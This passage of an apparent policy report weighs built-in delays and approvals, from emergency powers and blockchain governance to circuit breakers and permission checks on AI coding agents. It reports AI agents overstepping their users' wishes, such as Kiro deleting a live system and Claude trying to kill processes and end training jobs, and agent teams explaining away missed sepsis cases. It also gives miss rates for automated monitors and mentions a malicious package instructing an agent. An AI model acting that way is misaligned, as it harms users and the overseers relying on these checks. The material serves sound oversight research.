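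The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that each renewal of emergency powers should need a larger majority. The executive could act alone for a week or two, after which a simple majority of the legislature could approve two more months. Further two-month extensions would need 60%, then 70%, then 80%. The idea is attractive because a minority could end emergency powers that had become a way of governing, while powers needed in a real catastrophe would probably keep wide support. But once the threshold reached 80%, 21% of the members could also end powers that were still needed.

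There is very little evidence on how rising majorities work in practice. South Africa's constitution has a mild version: the National Assembly can first extend a state of emergency by a simple majority, but later extensions need 60%. During the pandemic the government instead used an ordinary disaster law, under which a minister extended the special rules month by month for about two years. That law gave the government fewer powers than a state of emergency would have, so the stricter rule may still have helped. But a strict voting rule for one kind of emergency is not much use if a government can get most of the powers it wants by declaring another kind.

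Reviewing decisions afterward delays a crisis response the least, and it has exposed mistakes, but it has done less to prevent them. The inspector general published the audit of the coronavirus test more than three and a half years after the kits failed. The Campbell ruling came almost 16 months after the first order, too late to recover most of the money. Software teams that do the paperwork for an emergency change after making it can often undo the change, but coal mined in Wyoming can't be put back in the ground. For actions that can't be undone, a judge or another independent official would need to review the claimed emergency within days.

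## What have built-in delays done in finance and software?

A faulty trading program can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in an hour, so a judge who reviews an emergency within days would be far too late to stop it. Finance and software companies have spent decades deciding when to slow down instructions that computers carry out almost instantly, and their experience is the closest precedent for AI agents.

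### The bug nobody could stop

Compound is a lending program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. People who hold its token, COMP, vote on changes to its code. An approved change then waits in a *time lock*, a built-in delay before the software executes it. In 2021 the whole process took at least seven days, including about two in the time lock. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that the aim was to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through.

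In September 2021, COMP holders unanimously approved an update to how Compound rewards its users with COMP. A bug in the update let some users claim far more than they were due. On the first night, the founder of the company that built Compound said that nobody had any controls to stop the payments, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021). Users had already claimed about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million.

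| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 21 | A developer proposes the update |
| September 29 | The update takes effect and the overpayments begin. Within hours, someone proposes switching off all COMP rewards |
| October 3 | The founder reports that another 202,000 COMP has become available to claim |
| October 6 | The person who proposed the switch-off cancels it, although 87% of the votes were in favor |
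| October 7 | Holders unanimously approve a repair |
| October 8 or 9 (accounts differ) | The repair takes effect |

The proposal to pause payments failed because it would have broken several outside services that relied on claiming COMP (Compound Digest, *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters*, 2021). The eventual repair let most users keep claiming.

Estimates of the loss range from about $80 million to $162 million, mainly because they count different things. The lowest counts only the 280,000 COMP that the faulty code could pay out at first. Bloomberg News' *DeFi Platform's Mistaken Token Giveaway Climbs to $160 Million* adds the second batch. But by mid-October users had returned 163,000 COMP, and another 130,000 had never been paid out, which left about 200,000 missing, worth roughly $60 million at the time.

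A quick way to pause payments would not have saved all the COMP, because so much left in the first few hours. It could have protected the second batch, worth about $64 million, which became available four days later. The delay also failed at its main purpose, which was to let people catch bugs before an update took effect. The faulty update was public for eight days, but none of the people who voted on it stopped it, and Compound had not made sure that anyone looked for bugs.

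### The emergency route at Beanstalk

Beanstalk, a program that issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar, let a two-thirds majority approve emergency changes to its rules after one day instead of waiting for the normal vote to finish. On April 17, 2022, an attacker who had briefly gained control of the vote used this emergency process to take users' money.

News reports put the loss from the Beanstalk exploit at $182 million. The security firm Halborn calculates that the attacker kept $76 million and used much of the rest to repay a loan. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the developers' own statement, puts the theft at about $77 million.

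Beanstalk's emergency route had a one-day delay, and nobody blocked the thief's proposal during it, so the theft doesn't clearly show that Compound was right to make everyone wait. The more serious flaw was that the route could be used to move money. An emergency power that could only freeze the program would have been much less useful to a thief. The developers paused Beanstalk only after the money was gone.

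### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The trading firm Knight Capital had neither a delay nor an automatic stop. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the American financial regulator, describes how a technician installing new code in July 2012 missed one of eight servers. When the stock market opened on August 1, old code on that server began sending orders without tracking how many shares it had already traded. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

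Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff hurriedly removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old code too and increased the damage.

The SEC thinks that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. The check might have delayed a new feature by an hour without slowing any customer's order. An automatic limit would have been only slightly more disruptive. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the trading. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, so at an even pace it would have passed $2 million in about a second. A limit that low might also have stopped legitimate trading on a busy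 day, but at the same pace even a $100 million limit would have stopped the faulty server in under a minute.

### Do trading halts calm a market?

Stock exchanges can also stop trading for everyone. In the United States, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Regulators introduced these halts, called circuit breakers, after the crash of 1987 to give investors time to take in the news instead of selling in a panic.

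Investors who expect a trading halt may rush to sell before it begins, a danger economists call the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modeled this effect in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* and tested the predictions on trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold for a halt, prices swung more sharply, large falls became more likely and trading increased.

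In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker with a threshold of only 5%, which halted trading on two of its first four days. Regulators quickly abolished it, as Vereckey recounts in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts did not calm the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to the news.

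The four American trading halts of March 2020 seem to have worked better. The WFE, the stock exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterward. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that buyers returned to the stocks that had fallen most. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold for a halt, though on three of the four days the market then stayed close to it.

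None of this shows what would have happened without the halts. All four came in the same crisis, and the exchanges have an interest in defending their own rules. The evidence for a magnet effect is also uncertain, because a market falling on terrible news will become more volatile as it approaches the threshold, even if nobody is afraid of a halt. The effect is probably a serious problem when an ordinary bad day can bring the market close to the threshold, and a smaller one when the threshold is far away.

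Chen recommends wider thresholds in more volatile markets, and halts triggered by signs of disorderly trading instead of price alone. South Korea may need to consider these changes. On November 6, 2026, its main index fell more than 8% within three minutes of opening, which stopped trading for 20 minutes. Yonhap's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that this was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year. Soon after trading resumed, the exchange also had to restrict automated selling, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026).

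### Holding suspicious payments

British banks can delay a single payment without delaying others. They normally have to complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 30, 2024, they have been able to take up to 72 hours longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer and they need the time to investigate. The bank must normally tell the customer about the delay, and it must cover any resulting interest or charges.

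This targeting makes a big difference to the cost test. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 suspicious payments of £3,000 each, one in ten is fraudulent, and the bank's investigation stops half of the frauds. The hold saves £150,000 and delays 900 honest payments, so it is worthwhile if each delay does less than about £167 of harm. If the bank instead held every payment, and only one in 10,000 was fraudulent, each honest payment's delay would have to do less than about 15p of harm.

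It is hard to tell whether the rule has reduced fraud. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported that people lost about £451 million in 2024 to scams that tricked them into sending money, 2% less than in 2023. But the rule applied for only the last two months of that year, and losses in the first half of 2025 were 12% higher than a year earlier. Banks had to start refunding most victims in the same month that the rule began, which gave them a strong reason to stop scams anyway. There seem to be no published figures on how often banks use the extra time or how many held payments turn out to be legitimate.

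The hold will also do little for a victim who trusts the scammer more than the bank. Some scammers coach their victims to expect a warning and ignore it. The extra days help most when the bank learns something the customer doesn't know, for example that other people have reported the same account.

### Security updates

Delaying a security update leaves a computer open to attack, but a faulty update can do as much harm as an attacker. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

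Many of CrowdStrike's customers had chosen to run slightly older versions of its main program so that other people would discover any faults first. That setting did not cover the small, frequent updates about new threats, and CrowdStrike sent the faulty one to everyone at once. If it had started with 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company now releases these updates in stages and lets customers delay them.

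Waiting has since become more dangerous, because AI helps both defenders and attackers find flaws. Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, used to hold off on installing updates while other organizations discovered whether they broke anything. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) argues that companies can no longer safely wait. In the fall of 2026, attackers began exploiting newly announced flaws in PHP, a programming language used by most websites, within days. The number of updates has also risen sharply. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*.

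In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, American air traffic and the National Security Agency (NSA). Stanciuc relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress that rushed fixes were to blame. The evidence is strongest for the NSA, whose classified network was disrupted for three days. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) quotes the director of national intelligence as saying that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after staff installed PHP fixes.

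The other outages fit this explanation less well. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and said that AI was not the cause. Months of use had not exposed the defect, so waiting longer before installing a fix does not guarantee that the fix is safe either.

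Whether a company should wait to install a security update depends on how likely an attack is in the meantime. Suppose an update has a 2% chance of causing a $1 million outage, and waiting a day would reveal half of such faults in time to avoid the outage. Waiting saves an average of $10,000. If the chance of a $10 million break-in that day is 0.05%, waiting costs an average of $5,000 and is worthwhile. If attackers are already using the flaw and the chance is 1%, waiting costs an average of $100,000, and the company should install the update immediately.

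Waiting to see whether an update causes problems also works only if somebody else installs it first. If every company waited a week, they would know almost as little about the update at the end of the week as at the start. A company can avoid relying on others by updating a few of its less important machines first, then the rest within hours if nothing breaks.

### What separates useful delays from harmful ones

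Compound applied the same seven-day process to a change that could pay out money and to one that would stop the payments. Delaying a payment can prevent a loss that may be impossible to reverse, but losses continue while a stop is delayed. The stop also has to be safe. Switching off Compound's rewards would have broken other services, and halting a whole stock market traps people who need to sell.

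As in the marsh example, a delay helps only if people learn something from it. A company that updates 1% of its machines first will soon see whether they crash. Compound's voters had eight days, but nobody was required to run a test. Investors who see a trading halt coming may make the problem worse before the halt begins.

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) provides the best evidence on how quickly people can stop a program. It covers 705 attacks and failures involving blockchain programs. For 52 of them, Elem and Talmon could verify how the people responsible for the program intervened. Where a few people held keys that could stop the program, they typically contained the damage in about 30 minutes. Appointed councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks.

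The key holders were faster but succeeded in 38% of their cases, compared with 54% for councils. The councils handled only nine cases, so the difference may mean little. Votes had the highest success rate, 88%, but there were only five, and most involved recovering money after someone else had contained the attack.

The November 2025 attack on Balancer, a trading program, offers a cleaner comparison because its developers had given themselves a time-limited power to pause each group of funds. Where that power had expired, nobody could pause the funds and the attack succeeded. In newer groups, the developers could still pause the funds, and they contained the loss. In the older groups, the expiry date had removed the power to stop a theft, though such dates are a good protection against governments that cling to emergency powers.

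The developers had a reason for the expiry date, since someone who can freeze a program can also abuse that power or have their keys stolen. Elem and Talmon therefore treat the power as a drawback even if nobody ever uses it. Limiting what each person can freeze is one way to reduce that drawback. Interventions that affected only certain accounts or features worked at least as well as those that stopped a whole program or network, and were slightly faster. The types of attack may have differed, but there is little sign that stopping everything works better.

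Some thefts finish in a single transaction, so even a 30-minute response is too late. In January 2026 the blockchain network Linea adopted a system that simulates each transaction before carrying it out and rejects any that would break a rule written by the program's developers. Elem and Talmon describe it as having no false positives by construction, which is true only in the sense that it enforces the rules exactly as written. A badly written rule could still block honest transactions.

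## Do human approvals stop dangerous actions by AI agents?

Linea's system can reject a transaction that breaks a written rule, but an AI agent can do harm in ways that no rule anticipates. Developers have therefore relied heavily on people. A coding agent, which writes and runs software on its user's computer, has usually asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. The request takes only seconds to answer, but whether it is worth even that short delay depends on d, the chance that the user will catch a dangerous request.

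### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. That doesn't prove they are careless, because if only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. But users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they are willing to say no. Some of the difference in rejection rates arises because a plan gives people more to disagree with, and a user may reject one for being clumsy rather than dangerous.

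To measure whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic also ran the commands through an automated check, in which an AI model reads each proposed action and blocks risky ones. The check stopped 937 of them (89%).

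The published figures also show how often the two overlapped:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check, since they caught only six of the 116 commands that got past the automated one. People might read requests more carefully if they saw only the few that an automated check had flagged, but the study didn't test that.

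Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, while the automated check did equally well throughout. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, and the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

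A drop of that size can still determine whether an approval request is worth making. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and would do $50,000 of damage, and a programmer spends ten seconds, worth about 28 cents, reading each request. A reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous commands saves an average of 85 cents per request, but one who catches 5% saves 25 cents, less than the cost of reading it.

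### How far to trust the 89%

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the study a week before it began making the automated check the default for many customers. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer who could lose a real database. Knowing that they were being evaluated, however, may have made them more careful. The automated check still let through 11% of the commands, although they were clearly dangerous.

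Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The difference makes it less likely that the artificial setting alone explains the main result. But users had chosen which mode to use, and an AI model graded the harm.

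An independent test produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits were not, such as how much the agent could delete while cleaning up. The automated check missed 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that it didn't examine changes to files inside the user's project, which made up more than a third of all actions. Agents could often do the same damage by editing a file as by running a command. Among the actions it did examine, the check still missed 70% of the bad ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

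Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases and tested the April version, which Anthropic has since strengthened. But Anthropic had found a similar weakness itself. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, about nine, while blocking only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't clearly permit overwriting its history.

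The 89% figure is therefore a fair guide to blatant danger, but less useful for cases that depend on what the user meant. In both articles, Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any such check could stop an agent from following a malicious package's instructions to install an innocent-sounding program that steals data.

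### Do people read what they approve?

Many software practitioners admit that they don't read an agent's permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so the truth is probably worse. One interviewee thought that careful reading defeated the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Still, 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

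Developers who review code carefully don't seem much more careful about approving actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference is small enough to be chance. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

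Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more problems and also approve more actions. Warning people about past accidents may therefore achieve little. Developers who inspected a line-by-line list of changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, perhaps because they had something concrete to look at.

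People can do far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

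Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. Yan described each action in plain language, the participants knew what the day's tasks required, and more than a third of the requests were bad. Someone who expects one dangerous command in thousands has much less reason to check each one. The two rates also measure different things, because some of Yan's participants may have approved unrequested actions because they were happy with the extra help. They approved 88% of the unrequested calls to the airport but only 21% of the public posts announcing that the user was traveling.

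Asking people for approval less often didn't help in Yan's experiment. In a second group, a model cleared eight harmless actions and left people to decide the other ten, and they blocked 53.9% of the overreach. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, whereas the first group approved 40%. Yan can't explain the difference, but writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported feeling well in control.

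Eighteen actions may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't refute the case for asking for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks for help 500 times a day can be less safe than one that asks five times, because routine requests use up attention that reviewers need for the dangerous one. But it is hard to choose which five actions to ask about. When human reviewers labeled 125 agent actions as risky or not, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

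Well-timed requests can save time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents on tasks such as online shopping and image editing. A mathematical model chose when some of the checks happened by weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to redo work after a mistake. Compared with checking only at the end, this cut the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred it. Nearly all the benefit came from catching early mistakes, and when the mistake came late, the extra checks made the task slightly longer. The experiment measured time, so it doesn't show whether checks timed this way would help people catch dangerous actions.

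### The Amazon outages

An approval step can't stop an agent that is able to act without it. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes to a live system. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the system, which caused a 13-hour outage. A change like this would usually have needed a second person's approval, but this one didn't because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

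When the Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, Amazon replied that user error and badly configured access had caused it, not AI, and that it had affected one service in one region. A person with the same permissions could have done the same damage with an ordinary tool, though someone deleting a live system by hand would probably have had more time to reconsider. The second approval was customary, but the software didn't enforce it. Amazon later required a colleague's review for access to live systems.

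In March 2026, after a series of outages in its online store, Amazon planned to add "controlled friction", in the words of an internal document, to changes to its most important retail systems. The Financial Times reported that AI-assisted changes had contributed to the outages, and that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for such changes. Amazon disputed both points, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, that none had involved code written by AI, and that it had not introduced the approval rule.

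Outsiders can't settle that dispute without the incident records, but the two policies are very different. Extra checks on the most important systems match scrutiny to the damage a change could do, as risk tiering should. A rule for all AI-assisted changes would send senior engineers a stream of mostly harmless requests, and Anthropic's testers did worst under those conditions. The survey evidence on software change boards also gives little reason to expect that another signature alone would prevent failures.

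### Can agents check one another?

Agents don't get bored, so a company might ask them to review each other's work instead of relying on people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to prioritize either safety or cost.

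With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the two weakest. But more capable models don't always have bigger gaps. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

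Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Each agent in the team wrote its own part of the program. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and see that it was missing sick patients. When they did, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. In the sepsis task, these differences statistically accounted for about 84% of the gap. The link was weaker for the news recommender.

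Adding approvals didn't reliably help. The gap mostly remained when no agent could finish its part until a reviewer had approved it, even in versions where reviewers were also told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Jerry Menikoff worried that when many ethics boards review a medical study, each may feel less responsible for it, and this seems to apply to software too. In the sepsis task, telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either.

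Naming one agent as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file, including the other agents'. Having a lead helped unevenly on its own. It was the most reliable remedy when the team's manager also wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, which brought the sepsis teams back to roughly the single agent's level.

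The study used only Claude models, two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and another Claude model judged how the agents had behaved. It also treats the single agent's choice as the right one, although the two goals conflicted. Teams that caught fewer cases also spent less money, and a hospital would have to decide how much extra cost to accept. Still, missing so many cases of a deadly condition is hard to defend when the agents often hadn't checked how many they were missing.

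### What makes an approval real?

To stop a dangerous action, the approver has to be able to see what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The users' review was part of the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request told the user too little (some reports involved both). For example, a request may show only a routine command to build a program, while a malicious component of that program reads the user's login keys. Reading the request carefully wouldn't reveal this, but a list of the files the command would touch might.

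What people are asked also matters. An automated check can recognize a command that wipes a disk, and it won't get worse at this after 50 requests. It is much less reliable at judging whether "clean up the old branches" meant the copies on a shared server as well as the user's own. The user knows the answer, so asking them about this is a better use of their attention than asking them to approve another command.

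Reviewers can miss faults even when they actively check an agent's work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people supervise a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 faults. In 65 of the 71 cases they had done more than the required test, but often they just reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task the program ignored refunds, and testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed this immediately. After 79% of the misses, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers whether they are sure offers little protection.

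Someone must also have the job of looking for the problem and the power to stop the action. The safety lead had both, while Compound's voters had only the power to stop it. In Amazon's December outage, nobody had to give a second approval.

An organization can test whether its approvals work by occasionally submitting a fake dangerous request, as the Government Accountability Office did with ethics boards. Without such a test, it won't know whether its reviewers catch 60% of dangerous actions or 5%. The tests might also keep reviewers alert, though probably not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

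## How can delays on AI-executed instructions be targeted?

Most of what an agent does is harmless, and people often miss the rare harmful request. It therefore makes sense to delay an instruction only when a check is likely to prevent more harm than it causes.

A lot depends on who does the checking. In the first worked example of the cost test, where one instruction in 1,000 would do $1 million of damage, a check that caught half of the harmful ones saved $500 per instruction and cost about $200. If reviewers catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the check saves

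0.001 × 0.136 × $1,000,000 = $136

which is less than it costs. At the automated check's 89%, it saves $890 and passes easily. The break-even point is a catch rate of about 20%.

If the reviewer answers in ten seconds instead of an hour, the cost falls to about $100, and even the 13.6% check is worth having. The automated check would cost more than it saves at the rates Ji and colleagues found in their hard cases. It caught 30% of the bad actions it examined there and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones, which would save $300 per instruction and cost about $3,300. The $3,300 is probably an overestimate, because Anthropic reports that Claude usually finds a safer route or asks the user after a block, so the value of the task is rarely lost.

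### Four features of an instruction

Most published proposals start with whether the action can be undone. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising agents, developers label each type of action in advance. The system asks the user before taking actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and immediately carries out actions that never are, such as scrolling. For actions that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

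OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, sets three levels of user involvement. The user must take over for the last step of changing a password. The agent must ask immediately before deleting data, sending a message or confirming a payment. For uploading or renaming a file, permission in the original instruction can be enough. The two systems treat uploads differently, and either could be right depending on where the file goes. A user can remove a file from a private folder, but strangers may copy a file from a public site before the user removes it.

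*AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how well agents handle risk, separately rates whether someone can stop an action before it takes effect and whether anyone can undo its effects afterward. A delay gives people time to stop the action, but it can be unnecessary if a good backup lets them undo the effects.

The number of people or systems an action reaches also matters. The blog post *The Write Side of the Agent* (tianpan.co, 2026) compares changing a preference on one record with notifying 50,000 users. Even if both are technically reversible, they need different levels of approval. In Claude Code, Anthropic blocks Claude from changing anything in a shared group of computers beyond the resource the user named, but lets it delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session.

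Published proposals tend to neglect the harm an hour's delay can do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists 11 task characteristics, including importance, uncertainty and reversibility, but not the harm from waiting. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sorts actions by impact and reversibility into those an agent may take alone, those it must report and those it needs approval for. In *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI considers the stakes, reversibility and what the agent's design lets it do.

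Approval rules that ignore the harm caused by delay can be wrong in an emergency. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, treats sending communications as irreversible and suggests human approval for it. An agent that applied this to a fire evacuation warning would wait for permission while the fire spread.

The fourth feature is whether the instruction uses force or power against people who didn't give it and usually can't cancel it. OpenAI's guide has no entry for force, since it is about operating ordinary software. IMDA's closest recommendation is human approval for final decisions in areas such as healthcare and law. Anthropic goes further. It wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power and to avoid actions that could do severe or irreversible harm, even when someone asks for them. It also counts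 needless check-ins on simple tasks as a failure.

### Applying the cost test to four instructions

Suppose a review takes an hour, catches half the harmful instructions and wrongly blocks one good instruction in 100. The other numbers are invented, with each life valued at $10 million.

| Instruction | Chance it is wrong | Damage if wrong | Cost of an hour's delay | Value if right | Check saves | Check costs |
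|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a failed server | 1% | $5,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $25 | $10,100 |
| Send an evacuation warning | 10% | $5 million | $20 million | $100 million | $250,000 | $18.9 million |
| Delete a company's records | 1% | $20 million | $100 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $200 |
| Detain 100 people | 20% | $5 million | $100,000 | $1 million | $500,000 | $88,000 |

The agent should restart the server immediately. A mistaken restart does little damage, and every hour of waiting is expensive.

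The evacuation warning should also go out with almost no delay, even though it reaches thousands of people and can't be recalled. Even an instant review would fail the test if it wrongly blocked one good warning in 100, because those errors alone would cost $900,000 on average. A better design would send the warning after a short countdown unless a duty officer cancels it. If the officer caught half of the false alarms and never canceled a real warning, a countdown of up to about 50 seconds would be worthwhile.

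Being able to correct a false alarm quickly may matter more than adding another confirmation step. In January 2018 an official in Hawaii sent the public a false warning of a missile attack. The software had asked him to confirm it, but he later said he had believed the attack was real. The state took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because it had no message ready.

Deleting the records is the clearest case for a delay. Even a 30-day wait would cost only about $71,000, less than the $100,000 the check saves. This assumes somebody uses the time to look at what the agent is about to delete.

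By this test, the detention order should also be checked, but nobody should rely on the test there, because the person giving the order supplies most of the numbers. If that person claims that an attack is coming and that waiting costs $1 million an hour, the check's cost rises to about $808,000, and under the test people should be detained immediately. The table also prices a wrongful detention at $50,000 per person, which implies that a government can buy the right to detain innocent people. A firm rule is safer. An agent should never detain people on its own authority, and a person with the legal power to detain them should make the decision and answer to a court.

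### Stop fast and start slowly

Unlike Compound's voting process, an agent's controls can let anyone responsible for a system pause the agent at once but require a check before restarting it. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatically cancelling an agent's permissions, along with any it has passed to other agents, if its behavior suddenly looks suspicious. Claude Code has a milder version, in which the program normally goes back to asking the user after the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

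Only pauses that someone can easily lift should skip review, because some stops are destructive. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran.

IMDA recommends denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. This works well for deleting records but badly for an evacuation warning, because refusing to act can also do harm. In the example, waiting an hour for a missing duty officer would cost an average of $18 million, compared with $500,000 for sending the warning unchecked. The default should therefore depend on the instruction. Likewise, the default when a permit office misses its deadline should depend on the permit.

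### Take the smallest reversible step first

OpenAI advises developers to let an agent do as much safe work as it can, then pause just before the risky step. An agent buying shoes can find the right pair and fill in the order before asking, so the user approves an exact item and price instead of a vague plan. However, the agent must ask before typing sensitive data into a form, because typing it counts as sending it. Asking late can also stall the task, since the user may have left by then.

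A company can often delay only the irreversible part of an instruction. An agent told to delete records, for example, could move them to storage where staff can still restore them for 30 days. The company clears its system immediately and has a month to notice a mistake. This works less well when the purpose is to destroy the data, such as when a customer has a legal right to have it erased.

The same approach would help the finance director who misread a spreadsheet. The agent could send $1 to the account first and ask the intended recipient whether it arrived.

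### Send unusual actions to a named person

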